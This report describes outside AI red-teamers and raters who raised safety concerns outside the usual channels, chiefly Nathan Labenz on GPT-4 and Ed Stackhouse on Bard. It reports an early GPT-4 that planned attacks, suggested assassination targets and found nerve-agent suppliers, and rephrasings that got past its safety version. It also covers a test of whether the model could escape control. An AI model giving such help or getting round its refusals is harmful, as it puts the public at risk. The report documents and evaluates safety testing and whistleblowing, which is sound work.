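# Outside testers and raters who took AI safety concerns public

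## Who outside testers and raters are, and what a sanctioned channel is

Companies that develop AI models such as GPT-4 and Gemini depend on many people they do not employ. Academics and other experts attack a model before release to find where it fails. Hourly workers score its answers or label its training data, and specialist organisations measure what it can do. These people often see a model's faults well before the public does. But companies mostly write their procedures for raising concerns for their own employees, so an outsider with a concern may know only one person at the developer, or nobody. Between 2022 and 2026, several outsiders took their concerns to a board member, Congress or the press, or published them online.

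In this report, an outside tester is someone a developer does not employ but allows to use a model, before or around its release, to find faults or give feedback. A red-teamer is an outside tester the developer asks to make the model behave badly. Raters score a model's answers against written guidelines, and annotators label the text, images or video that a developer uses to train or check a model. Most raters and annotators work for a supplier, an outsourcing firm that sells their work to the developer.

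### Four positions

An invited red-teamer usually has another job. OpenAI hired 50 academics and experts to probe GPT-4 over six months before its release. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them for *OpenAI's red team*, a Financial Times article. The testers each spent 10 to 40 hours on the work, and OpenAI paid most of those interviewed about $100 an hour. Andrew White, a chemical engineer, got the unrefined model to suggest a new nerve agent. He then used plug-ins to give the model scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found a place that could make the agent. OpenAI used the testers' findings to retrain the model before launch.

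OpenAI (2023) later set up a standing Red Teaming Network, whose members it selects for individual projects, for as little as five hours' work a year. It pays them, has them sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and warns them that a project may stay confidential indefinitely. It also tells them not to expect work on every model, so a red-teamer's connection with the company can lapse without anyone deciding to end it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) shows how far such an NDA can reach. The program offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that could make the model answer all five of its biological-safety questions, and its NDA covers every prompt, answer, finding and communication.

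Early-access users get a model before the public does, in return for trying it out. A safety researcher might run experiments on it, for example, or an artist might make films with it. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety and security researchers to apply for access to the company's next frontier models, under a scheme separate from its red teaming and its work with testing organisations. The developer decides who gets access and on what terms, and it can end the arrangement by switching off a user's account. It does not generally manage the users' work, and they usually earn their living elsewhere.

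Raters and annotators have at least one company between them and the developer, often two. Google, which is owned by Alphabet, buys the work of Gemini raters from GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study of US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, reports that GlobalLogic employs some of these raters directly and takes others from at least seven staffing firms. The supplier or staffing firm pays their wages, and the supplier sets the pace of work. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, Fraizer's 2025 article for The Nation, quotes Google's view of who is responsible for these workers: "These individuals are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet."

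Raters see individual tasks but seldom the product. Their NDAs are so broad that one worker complained to AWU-CWA and TechEquity about being unable to describe the job on a résumé. Seventy per cent of the workers surveyed had to consider signing a consent form for violent or disturbing material, and 11% said their employer would fire them if they refused. The work can stop abruptly. About 31% had been suspended, nearly always without pay. Rachael Sawyer, who works on GlobalLogic's Google projects through a subcontractor, told Fraizer that colleagues learned they had been laid off when their logins failed on a Monday morning.

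A contracted evaluation group is an organisation with its own managers and reputation to protect. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do and whether developers might lose control of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the usual terms. OpenAI offers every assessor compensation, either in cash or in free use of its models, and the compensation never depends on the results. Some groups decline the money. METR is funded by donations and accepts no funding from AI companies, though they give it a significant amount of free access to their models.

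Evaluation groups can see more than the other outsiders. OpenAI has given them early snapshots of models, versions without the usual safety mitigations and, in some cases, the model's written reasoning. In exchange, they sign an NDA and submit anything they want to publish for written approval. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released define confidential information to include the output of any unreleased model version and whatever the evaluator discovered by using it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) adds that evaluators may publish without approval once the model is out, provided they ran their tests on the released version. An evaluator who finds a fault in an early snapshot can therefore discuss it freely if they find it again in the released version. If the fault has disappeared, or the snapshot never ships, the evaluator needs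 OpenAI's consent or must wait out a two-year limit, which appears in one of the excerpts and does not cover trade secrets.

Researchers at such a group must also follow the group's own rules. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff not to comment on developers based on non-public information. Only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model know which developer it belongs to, and even among themselves they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda".

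Evaluation groups have gained some freedom. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its early work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude was all under NDA, and that it had no right or responsibility to disclose its findings outside the companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the group access to internal models and private information without getting the right to approve the final text. They could still redact their own non-public information, and any of them could have withdrawn partway through without the public learning of it. Evaluation groups don't work under a supplier, but they can lose future access. METR wrote that it needs good working relations with the companies, and that these affected the design of the exercise and how hard it contested redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that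 it judged neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

### What happens to a rating

In a typical task, a rater reads a question and two answers and marks the better one, or scores a single answer for accuracy, tone and relevance. The developer can use that judgement in two quite different ways.

One use is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer collects many such choices and commonly trains a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. The developer then adjusts the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Workers may also write good answers for the main model to imitate, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

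The other use is to measure a new version against an old one. The developer puts the same questions to both, has people score the answers, and treats the scores as evidence of whether the new version is good enough to ship. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for the supplier Telus, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a similar comparison in search, in which Google runs one query through two versions of its algorithm and shows him the results side by side.

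A rater seldom knows which of these a task is for. The screen, guidelines and timer can look the same in both cases. The developer has no need to explain the purpose, and a supplier two contracts away may not know it either. One worker on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's task marketplace, had labelled satellite images and was still wondering what they were used for.

An evaluator at Cynet, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a model's answer that ginkgo could control tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder. The evaluator called this "completely false". If the answer was raw material for training, a low score is the intended remedy. If it came from a version about to go public, the low score is one figure in an average, and the advice may reach patients. The evaluator can't tell which is true from the task alone, and so has no good way to judge whether to escalate the matter,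 which means taking it past their contact person to someone with more authority.

### What counts as a sanctioned channel

A sanctioned channel is a route that the developer, the supplier or the law has named in advance for raising concerns, and that the person is allowed to use. Outsiders have plenty of other contact with the companies they serve, and some of it is easy to mistake for a sanctioned channel.

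A task feedback form is for comments on one answer or one unclear instruction. The comments go to whoever runs the project and usually become more data. A bug report can bring a payment and a fix, but the developer decides what counts as a bug. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* considers flaws outside its listed categories only if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A tester who thinks a company is about to release a model too early has no such flaw to report. A labour grievance concerns pay, hours, discipline or the right to organise, and the people who hear it have no power over the model, only over the job.

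In practice, a complaint about working conditions can also be a warning about the quality of a model's training. Of the surveyed workers, 69% had to meet average times for each task, and more than half of those thought the times were often too short to do the task accurately. A grievance procedure can deal with the working conditions but not with the effect on training.

Whether a sanctioned channel is any use to an outsider depends on five tests:

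- The person's confidentiality terms permit its use.
- It reaches someone with authority over the model.
- It is independent of whoever manages the person.
- It returns an answer.
- It protects the person's work or access.

A channel can pass some of these tests and fail the rest. For example, a suggestion box in a warehouse that hires its packers through an agency passes the tests of permission and protection, because the packers are allowed to use it and an unsigned note protects them fairly well. It fails the other three because the packers' own supervisor opens the box, nobody can reply to an anonymous note, and the supervisor has no say over the conveyor belt that the note is about.

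Protection is the hardest test for outsiders to a dispute to judge. Retaliation means penalising someone because they raised a concern, and a loss that merely came afterwards does not establish it. Ricardo Levario, a GlobalLogic rater and prominent union organiser, filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi in February 2025, the day after a manager told raters that pay and benefits were not a suitable subject for conversation at work. Fraizer reports that a reply arrived at 8:59 on the Monday morning and that Levario had lost his job by 1 pm. The channel produced a quick reply but did not protect his job, and the reply came from the head of human resources at GlobalLogic, the company he had tried to go over. It is less clear whether the complaint caused his dismissal, because the company was already in open conflict with the union campaign. Levario took the matter to the National Labor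 Relations Board, the federal agency that hears such cases, but it then had too few members to act.

### How many people do this work

Nobody outside the companies knows how many data workers are behind the large models. AWU-CWA and TechEquity say that public data do not allow an exact figure, but they estimate "likely tens of thousands" from the size of contractors operating in the United States. Shannon Wait, an organiser with the Alphabet Workers Union, gave Fraizer an estimate for Google alone of as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. About 1,400 of them were raters at GlobalLogic in May 2025, down from 1,800 in January. Even if Wait's figure is several times too high, raters far outnumber the 50 people who red-teamed GPT-4.

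Both estimates come from the same union, so they do not corroborate each other. AWU-CWA is the Alphabet Workers Union, a local of the Communications Workers of America. It wrote the study with TechEquity, an advocacy organisation, according to the union's announcement, *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025). The union was organising GlobalLogic's raters at the time.

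The study draws on 160 survey responses and 15 interviews of about an hour each, collected between April and July 2025. The researchers tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through worker networks. Respondents named 28 suppliers, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. The survey form, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, stated that taking part was voluntary and that one aim was to help worker organisations build power. People with a complaint were probably more likely to fill it in. The study also has small inconsistencies, such as giving the share of independent contractors as 23% in the text and 19% in the table. The percentages describe the respondents, not the whole workforce. The accounts of how the work is organised are better evidence, because workers at different suppliers describe much the same arrangements.

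### Which cases can be studied

In each case below, an outsider raised a concern about a model or product, not just about pay or hours, through a route that nobody had agreed on in advance. Levario's complaint is a labour dispute by this definition, so it is not included.

Only cases that became public can be compared, and they are probably not typical, so they cannot show how often the ordinary reporting route fails. A fault that a tester reported and the developer quietly fixed leaves little trace. So does a worry that a rater kept private for fear of losing work, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity left most of their interviewees anonymous because of that fear. Many of the GPT-4 red-teamers who spoke to Murgia thought OpenAI had done a rigorous assessment, and the security testers among them found that the model's answers became considerably safer during the months of testing. The ordinary route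 seems to have worked for these people, so they had no reason to look for another.

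## The GPT-4 red-teamer who went to an OpenAI board member, 2022

Nathan Labenz was on the same red team as the testers who told Murgia that OpenAI had assessed GPT-4 rigorously, but he formed a much lower opinion of the testing while it was still going on. In the autumn of 2022 he warned OpenAI's staff that they did not have the model under control. They would not tell him what they planned to do about it, so he took the warning to a member of OpenAI's board. OpenAI then removed him from the red team. He first told the full story publicly in November 2023.

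Labenz is almost the only source for what happened. He gives his fullest account in an 80,000 Hours interview that includes about an hour of an episode of his own podcast.

### A customer with early access

Labenz co-founded Waymark, whose software makes video adverts for small businesses. Early in 2022, Waymark joined an OpenAI scheme that cost a couple of thousand dollars a month and included an account manager and technical advice. Labenz was soon giving OpenAI more advice than he took. In *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, a March 2023 episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he recalled that Waymark became known at OpenAI for useful feedback. In late August 2022, OpenAI emailed Waymark access to an unreleased, code-named model, which Labenz soon guessed was GPT-4. He had recently handed over as chief executive to a colleague to concentrate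 on AI, and he now put everything else aside to test the model.

Labenz first tested how capable the model was. Language models invent facts, and an amateur cannot easily spot the invented ones in medicine or law. He therefore replayed real consultations he had had with doctors, lawyers and dentists, and compared the model's advice with theirs. In one test he described a blob of material that an eccentric dentist had once stuck to the back of his tooth. The model replied that this did not sound like standard practice, suggested how the dentist might have hardened the material, and recommended removing it in much the same way a second dentist had. Within two weeks, Labenz was telling OpenAI to expect the model to transform the economy.

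The OpenAI employee who interviewed Labenz as a customer asked whether the model might be useful for knowledge work, but pointed out that earlier models had also looked like a big deal inside the company and then failed to catch on. Labenz was more confident in the model. He already preferred it to a visit to the doctor, and thought OpenAI had not understood what it had built. He asked whether there was a safety project he could join, and staff invited him to the red team's channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. He joined the red team while still representing a paying customer.

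### How the red team worked

In his November 2023 essay *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Labenz put the red team at about 30 people. He wrote that only half of them took much part and that most had little skill at prompting, or wording requests to get a model's best work. Some testers phrased their requests in ways that kept the model from reasoning step by step, then reported that it performed badly. One saw no improvement over GPT-3. Labenz posted better prompts for them, and for a while he wrote about half the messages in the channel.

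OpenAI's staff gave the testers little direction or feedback, but did tell them not to run benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to compare models. Labenz thought this rule was odd and partly got around it by typing in benchmark questions one at a time.

Murgia's figure of 50 testers over six months does not necessarily conflict with Labenz's 30. Labenz was there for about two months, so OpenAI may have added people after he left, and some testers may never have used the channel. He also judged the other testers' effort largely from their messages and LinkedIn profiles, so a chemist who tested alone and reported directly to OpenAI would have looked idle to him.

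Murgia lists Labenz among the testers she interviewed and says that the experts spent between 10 and 40 hours each. Labenz says he worked 80 hours a week for two months, which comes to more than 600. Either her range leaves him out or he has overstated his hours. If his figure is right, he worked about a third as many hours as the other 49 testers would have worked in total at 40 hours each. He was not paid, and although he had heard that others were, he never asked about it.

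### A model that refused nothing

Labenz calls the first version "purely helpful". OpenAI's training with human feedback had rewarded it for satisfying the user, without distinguishing innocent requests from harmful ones. The model would write racist material, plan a cyberattack or discuss ways to kill large numbers of people. When Labenz played an opponent of AI who wanted to slow the field down, it first suggested steps such as writing articles. When he asked for something more effective, it suggested assassination, which he had not mentioned, and then named possible targets with reasons for each.

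When Labenz later tried older models, they also answered some of these questions, but too superficially to be much use. GPT-4 could keep up a detailed conversation about an attack for ten rounds, as it could about a medical complaint.

OpenAI's own technical report on GPT-4 supports this part of his account. It includes examples of harmful answers from the early version, as Labenz pointed out on The Cognitive Revolution.

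Labenz also wanted to know whether the model could escape human control. The model could handle only a limited amount of text at once, about as much as a 45-minute conversation. To get around this limit, he set up a program that ran whatever code the model wrote and let it pass parts of a task to fresh copies of itself. The model began delegating immediately, but it kept failing at simple tasks. For example, Labenz asked whether Queen Elizabeth, who had just died, was still alive. The model searched the web and found the right pages, but then it checked a headline for one exact phrase, didn't find it, and concluded that she was alive. It then reviewed its own work and approved the answer.

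Labenz judged from tests like this that GPT-4 was not powerful enough to get out of control, even without safeguards. He had also worked briefly with the Alignment Research Center, which specialised in such tests, and considered its evidence on this question better than his own.

Late in the project, OpenAI gave the testers a "safety" version and told them to expect it to refuse requests in all the unsafe categories. It refused a dangerous request when it was stated plainly. But when Labenz slightly changed how he phrased the request, using techniques already familiar to experienced users, the model answered as the earlier version had. Every change he tried worked, and each took minutes at most to find.

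Labenz reported the problem. A member of staff asked whether he was sure he was using the new version, and said they had not been able to reproduce the result. He sent screenshots. The first version had not alarmed him this way, because he knew safeguards were still to come. Now OpenAI had added some, but they did not work, and the people running the test had apparently not noticed.

### What he asked OpenAI

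Labenz had already asked whether OpenAI would release the model as it was. Staff told him that it would not, that this was not the final version, and that OpenAI had not set a launch date. When he asked how well controlled the model would have to be before release, they said they could not share that.

OpenAI was releasing a new model roughly every 18 months, and he thought its models were becoming powerful much faster than the company was learning to control them. He then asked staff whether they had a plan for the next one. They said that they did, that he should trust them, and that they could not tell him anything about it.

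After the safety version failed, he pressed the staff again. He said he wanted only some reason to believe that the company's safeguards could keep up, not the training methods or the size of the model. They remained friendly but told him that this was outside the programme's scope.

OpenAI had reasons to be guarded with a customer who might talk, and Labenz accepted in March 2023 that much of the secrecy was justified. But because of it, he could not tell from the red team's channel whether the model was unfinished or the company was careless.

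He told the staff that they were putting him in an uncomfortable position. He was one of the most active testers, and if they couldn't tell him more, he felt he had to tell someone above them. He had not yet decided whether that person would be inside or outside OpenAI. He recalls that they answered, more or less, "You got to do what you got to do", and would not comment further.

If OpenAI had a sanctioned channel for testers, this was the obvious moment for staff to direct him to it. By his account, they did not name anyone he could speak to, but they did not tell him to keep his concerns to himself either. In the March 2023 episode he also mentioned sending written reports to "some broader leadership at OpenAI". He did not say when he sent them or whether anyone replied, so it is unclear whether he had contacted the company's senior managers before he went to the board.

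### The meeting with the director

Labenz next consulted a few friends in AI safety research who might know what OpenAI was planning. They had heard rumours about GPT-4 but no credible description of what it could do. He gave them one, drawing partly on the benchmark questions he had tried by hand. They shared his concern, and nearly all of them advised him to speak to someone on the board and not to go outside the chain of command yet.

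The advice made sense because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Labenz's friends told him that several directors had been chosen for their commitment to safe AI and would take him seriously. They put him in touch with one director, whom he does not name.

Labenz expected to compare notes with someone who already knew the model, but the director had never used it. They had seen a demonstration and heard that it was good, and were confident they could get access if they wanted it. By then Labenz, an outsider, had been using GPT-4 for two months. He urged the director to try it themselves and to look into whether OpenAI's safeguards were falling behind its models. The director thanked him and promised to do so.

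Directors of large companies do not usually test products themselves, but OpenAI's board had the unusual duty of judging whether the company was developing AI safely. In his essay, Labenz wrote that the director should have asked to try the model and that Altman should have made clear how much attention it needed.

### Why OpenAI removed him

Soon after the meeting, the red-team staff asked Labenz to join a video call. In the essay he gives their reason as "We've heard you're talking to people outside of OpenAI". They told him his part in the project was over. They had learned of the conversations from another red-teamer, one of the people he had consulted. Labenz believes this person feared that news of such a capable model would make other developers race to match it. He disagreed, but he doesn't accuse the person of bad faith.

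Labenz's account does not establish that he was removed as punishment for going to the board, though it looks that way because the removal came so soon after the meeting. The complaint against him was that he had talked to outsiders, and he had given several of them a detailed description of an unreleased product. A company might object to that whatever his motive. He argued on the call that he had acted responsibly, since he had not gone to the media or posted anything online and his friends had directed him to a board member, but the staff still removed him.

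Some evidence also suggests retaliation. Labenz spoke to his friends because he was deciding where to take a safety concern after staff had declined to help him with it. He told 80,000 Hours that the red-teamer who reported him had warned OpenAI that Labenz was considering some kind of escalation. OpenAI may have been protecting a secret, getting rid of a persistent critic, or both. If it was only protecting a secret, it removed him because of how he had sought advice, which is not retaliation in the strict sense.

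It is unclear what Labenz had agreed to keep confidential. He names no non-disclosure agreement in the interview and says only that in his position he "knew nothing and couldn't talk to anyone", which suggests he thought he was under some restriction. This might have come from Waymark's contract, the terms of the preview or an instruction from staff. Without the wording, nobody can say whether it covered a private conversation with a friend or one with an OpenAI director. A director is hard to describe as an outsider, so the conversation with the board was probably easier to defend than the ones that led to it.

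The director then wrote to Labenz, saying they had spoken to the team, had learned that he was guilty of "indiscretions" (the exact word, Labenz says), and would handle the matter internally from then on. According to the essay, OpenAI's staff had told the director not to trust him. The director had authority over the company and did not manage the red team. But the director checked a complaint about the red team's staff by asking those same staff, who had just removed the person who made it. Labenz got an assurance that the director would keep trying to make sure OpenAI acted safely, but he never heard what, if anything, the director found.

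His removal from the red team ended his say in the testing, but he lost no income because he was working unpaid. He may not have lost much testing time either, because he met the director at the end of his two-month window, although Murgia's figure of six months implies that other testers continued. Waymark remained a customer, and OpenAI continued to feature it on its website.

### How far the account can be trusted

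Labenz has told the story more than once, but the versions do not corroborate one another. The essay and the podcast episode date from the same few days in November 2023, and 80,000 Hours replayed the episode without investigating its claims. Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, disclosed that Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, sat on the board of the organisation that sponsored 80,000 Hours. He said this had given him no inside knowledge of the OpenAI board's affairs.

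In the March 2023 version, however, Labenz mentioned neither the director nor his own removal. He described the model, the secrecy and his worries at length, and then said "Eventually the program wound down". He had reasons for the omissions, but they would have given a listener the wrong idea of how his involvement ended.

The account also depends partly on his memory, which he admits is a limit. He says the director's remark about being able to get access feels tattooed on his brain, but that he has recalled it so often that the memory may have become distorted. The conversations with the red-team staff, the meeting and the call that ended his role also come from his recollection. Other parts are better supported, because he kept his test prompts, quotes messages he sent to OpenAI in August 2022, and received the director's reply as a written note.

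The only account of what OpenAI said in these conversations is his paraphrase. Murgia interviewed him for an April 2023 article, but it does not mention his removal.

Helen Toner, another former director, told *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch, which took place a few weeks after Labenz's meeting. *Ex-OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was briefly ousted as CEO* (2024) quotes her as saying, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." This makes it easier to believe that a director could know little about GPT-4. But Toner was accusing Altman of repeatedly lying to the board, so she was not a neutral witness, and her remark concerns a different product. It does not confirm that Labenz's meeting took place or what anyone said there.

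### Whether his concern was justified

Labenz told OpenAI that he supported releasing GPT-4 because he expected the benefits to outweigh the harm by a wide margin. He was more worried about the next generation, which he warned might be too dangerous to release if OpenAI made no progress on safety.

Labenz began to change his mind about OpenAI within weeks. In November 2022 it launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, although it already had the stronger GPT-4. Labenz took this to mean that the company was trying out its safeguards on a model whose failures would matter less. On the first day he ran his old red-team prompts through ChatGPT. People were already getting round its refusals, but doing so took some ingenuity, and the safeguards were much better than any he had seen in the autumn. He emailed the red-team staff to say how pleased he was, and they replied that there was more to come.

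Other news reassured him over the following year. He learned that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had been studying GPT-4 in parallel. Altman said publicly that AI could end in catastrophe. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team working on how to control future systems. In August, Labenz told Wiblin that he could hardly imagine a much better situation among the leading developers. He decided that he had seen a narrow slice of the work at a very early stage, as the staff had told him at the time.

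This counts against his fear that OpenAI was being negligent, but he may still have been right about what he saw. Some of what won him over was only a promise, the July commitment, which OpenAI had made just months earlier. In the November interview he still thought that models were improving faster than anyone's ability to control them, and he wanted OpenAI to reconsider trying to build AI that surpasses people at everything.

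One fault he had reported also gave him reason for doubt. During the red teaming, he had got the model to play a fraudster who wins a target's trust by message and extracts personal information, even though his request openly said this was a crime. He reported the fault to OpenAI in the required format, but the same request still worked when GPT-4 came out. He retested each new version and emailed OpenAI every time. The company thanked him for the feedback, but the model kept complying. GPT-4 Turbo, previewed in November 2023, finally refused the original request but still complied with a milder version that left out the references to crime.

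Labenz thought OpenAI could have fixed this with little effort but had not made it a priority. He could imagine a reasonable argument for that choice, since criminals could by then get similar help from freely available models. The company may also have had some way to detect fraud on a large scale. He asked about that once and got no answer. The ordinary reporting route has limits even when it works as intended. Labenz used the right form and address and received polite replies for over a year, but he never learned what OpenAI had decided or why.

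### Why he waited until November 2023

After his removal, Labenz thought about going to a major newspaper or a member of Congress, but decided to wait. The director had promised to look into the matter, the staff said they had plans, and Labenz could still speak out later. He also needed a break after neglecting the rest of his life for two months. Then ChatGPT came out, which removed much of the urgency.

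Two weeks after GPT-4's release, he devoted a podcast episode to the red teaming, and in May 2023 he discussed it again on the Future of Life Institute's *Nathan Labenz on the Cognitive Revolution, Red Teaming GPT-4, and Potential Dangers* (2023). He held back the meeting with the director, his removal and the details of the fraud test. The reasons he gave included that he did not want to advertise a technique to criminals, and that he thought people would take the story as an attack on a company he had come to respect, however carefully he told it.

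Labenz also had a business to protect. Waymark relied on OpenAI's models, and its staff were proud to appear on OpenAI's website. He says that he had already experienced some "tit for tat" from the company and did not want more. He reports no threat against Waymark, and his relations with the red-team staff improved after he left, but the possibility of retaliation made him cautious. The business relationship may also have affected how he eventually told the story, since he had a reason to be generous to a supplier, though as a podcast host he also had a reason to make the story dramatic.

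On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors gave few details, and Labenz thought his meeting might help explain what they meant. He recorded his account within days. He did not claim to have caused the dismissal, and suggested that his warning had at most planted a seed. Even that is uncertain, since Wiblin told his listeners that nearly everyone involved denied the dispute was about a particular safety issue, and that this was hard to reconcile with Labenz's explanation.

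### What OpenAI changed for later testers

Some time after his removal, Labenz wrote to the red-team staff again. He told them that it was risky to show people such disturbing behaviour and then tell them nothing about the plans for dealing with it. He predicted that some testers would become radicalised and might do something more drastic than consult a few friends. By his account, the staff acknowledged this and said that they had learned a lot from the first attempt and would do some things differently in future, though he does not say what.

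In July 2023, OpenAI and other leading developers made commitments at the White House that included independent testing of their most advanced models before release. Labenz had called for independent audits in his red-team report. He expected the commitment to make testers' positions more secure, and thought OpenAI could no longer drop someone for the kind of careful escalation he had attempted.

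OpenAI's standing Red Teaming Network, set up later that year, also gave testers more formal terms, with pay and a non-disclosure agreement. Labenz had joined through a Slack invitation, was unpaid and describes no such agreement. Written terms would have made it clearer to him what he could not discuss with his friends, but he would not have learned from them alone whom at OpenAI he could go to when the red-team staff had no more to say.

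## The Bard rater who wrote to Congress, 2023

Ed Stackhouse scored answers from Google's chatbot Bard. He had no contact at Google, whereas Labenz could at least message the OpenAI staff who ran his tests. On 15 May 2023 Stackhouse wrote to two US senators who were leading a hearing on the risks of AI. He warned them that raters had too little time to check Bard's longer answers, and that this could make the chatbot dangerous. Sixteen days later his employer, the Australian supplier Appen, dismissed him and five colleagues. It took them back in June, after their union filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB).

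### From search results to Bard

Stackhouse, then 49, has a disability and worked part-time from his home in North Carolina. He and Michelle Curtis, a colleague in Idaho, described the job as a lifeline in a June 2023 news story, *Raters helped train Google's AI. But after speaking out, they were fired*. Appen's raters had scored Google's search results for years. Early in 2023, as Google hurried to catch up with ChatGPT, it began having them score answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor.

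Stackhouse earned $14.50 an hour, which he said in his *Statement from Ed Stackhouse, Google rater, AI worker* (2023) was less than his daughter made at a fast-food restaurant. Google announced in 2019 that it would require its contractors to pay at least $15. Stackhouse and others had been organising with the Alphabet Workers Union for nearly a year for better pay and conditions, and had won their first rise in January 2023.

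The raters could not take a problem to Google in the same way. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg report, found that they could reach the company only through a "comments" entry on each task. They did not know where the answers came from or where their feedback went, and anything Google wanted to tell them came through Appen. Because each comment was meant for a single answer, it was a poor way to object to the deadlines on all of them. It is unclear whether Stackhouse had tried to report the accuracy problem to either company before he wrote to the senators, since accounts of the earlier campaign concern pay and conditions.

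### What he told the senators

Stackhouse wrote the letter with the help of fellow union members. He told the senators that raters "are often not given enough time to evaluate longer responses" and that their exploitation "could lead to a faulty and ultimately more dangerous product". Raters who cannot check an answer may give a good score to a false one.

He was especially worried about medicine, politics and law. *Google Bard AI fact checker gives damning statement*, an article about his interview with the technology news site The Register, quotes him saying that chatbots "sound so good that people will be convinced that AI is correct".

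### Two minutes for a ten-minute check

According to Stackhouse's September statement, raters often had two or three minutes for a task that took ten minutes to verify. They could do at most 20 to 30 per cent of the checking he thought necessary, and in practice less, because they also had to read the material and choose a score in that time. He told The Register that raters had two minutes for work that could take 15.

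Stackhouse used the example of someone asking Bard for the side effects of a prescription drug. If Bard lists ten and each takes a minute to look up, a rater with three minutes can check three. A rater who picks three at random has a 30 per cent chance of finding the mistake if one of the ten is wrong, and a 53 per cent chance of finding at least one if two are wrong. An experienced rater would do better by starting with the claims that look doubtful, but some false claims look as plausible as the true ones.

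Other raters described the same difficulty. Curtis said she might have five minutes to evaluate a detailed answer about the origins of the American Civil War. Raters who spoke to Insider that spring had between 60 seconds and several minutes per task. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* quotes one of them describing the problem as "Three hours of research to complete a 60-second task".

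Stackhouse said that an automated system locked raters out of their accounts if they took too long, leaving them without paid work until someone dealt with the matter days or weeks later. At $14.50 an hour, a two-minute task paid about 48 cents, while a rater who worked 20 hours a week would lose $290 in a one-week lockout.

Appen told raters they could release a task (hand it back unrated) if they did not have enough time for it, but Stackhouse said the system locked out people who released too many. Raters who were not locked out could still lose pay by releasing a task, because they might already have spent a minute finding out that they did not understand the subject. jmason.ie's *Links for 2023-04-06* (2023) reproduces a passage from Insider's report in which a rater says some people would rather "give it my best guess so I can keep that pay".

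A rater who guessed within the time limit avoided both penalties, and counting minutes and releases does not distinguish a lucky guess from a careful judgement. Stackhouse said most raters were as accurate as they could be in the time they had, so he was not accusing them of cheating. They were responding sensibly to rules that discouraged careful checking.

Penalising raters for handing back tasks also hid problems with those tasks from the companies. When many raters hand back the same task, its deadline is probably too short or it needs specialist knowledge. Raters who guess instead give Google a full set of scores with no sign of the problem. The American Bazaar reported that Google later stopped Gemini's raters from skipping prompts outside their expertise.

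Stackhouse did not say how slow a rater had to be, or how many tasks they had to release, before the system locked them out. If the system measured average speed, raters could have saved time on easy tasks and used it on hard ones. Google disputed the claim that an AI flagged workers for exceeding their time targets, but also told Bloomberg that Appen was responsible for all performance reviews. Appen did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

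### The dismissals

On 31 May, Appen emailed six raters, including Stackhouse and Curtis, to say it had ended their employment because of "business conditions". Minutes earlier, they had received an unsigned copy of a non-disclosure agreement, according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023). The union did not say whether any of the six had ever signed one.

Appen's revenue did fall by 30 per cent in 2023, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Part Ways With Key Partner In Bard Development*. Appen's *Update on cost management* (2024) puts the savings from that year's cost-cutting at $60 million a year. But the six had just received several emails offering bonuses to work longer hours on AI, and Curtis said that Appen was desperate to hire. A shortage of work is therefore unlikely to explain why Appen picked these six.

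The union filed its charge on 14 June. It named Google and Appen as joint employers, meaning that both controlled the raters' work and were answerable for their treatment. The union alleged that the companies had dismissed the six for organising, forbidden them to discuss the dismissals publicly and threatened that wages might fall if workers unionised. Google replied that the dispute was "a matter between the workers and their employer, Appen".

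On 23 June, nine days after the charge, Appen's human resources department told the six they would get their jobs back, with back pay. Stackhouse said he felt vindicated, and Curtis said she would not have got hers back if she had acted alone. In September, Stackhouse confirmed that they had returned, but said that "the threat of termination is always there".

The timing, the bonus offers and the quick reversal make retaliation likely, but it is less clear what Appen was retaliating against. Only Stackhouse sent the letter, but all six had been organising for months. The letter may have provoked the dismissals, or Appen may already have wanted to get rid of the organisers. Reinstating them was not an admission, since it may have cost less than fighting the charge.

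American labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions. This gave Stackhouse some protection, because his warning about Bard was also a complaint about his deadlines. Labenz had no employer in the matter, so he could not file a charge like Stackhouse's.

### How the charge ended

The NLRB has not published an outcome. Its docket, *Google LLC and Appen as Joint Employers* (2023), still listed the case as open in April 2025, almost two years after the raters got their jobs back. The only entry was the original charge. The docket showed no withdrawal, whereas the NLRB (2019) recorded approving one 13 days after someone brought an earlier retaliation charge against the same two companies in March 2019. The NLRB warns that its dockets do not list every action in a case, so the parties may have settled privately.

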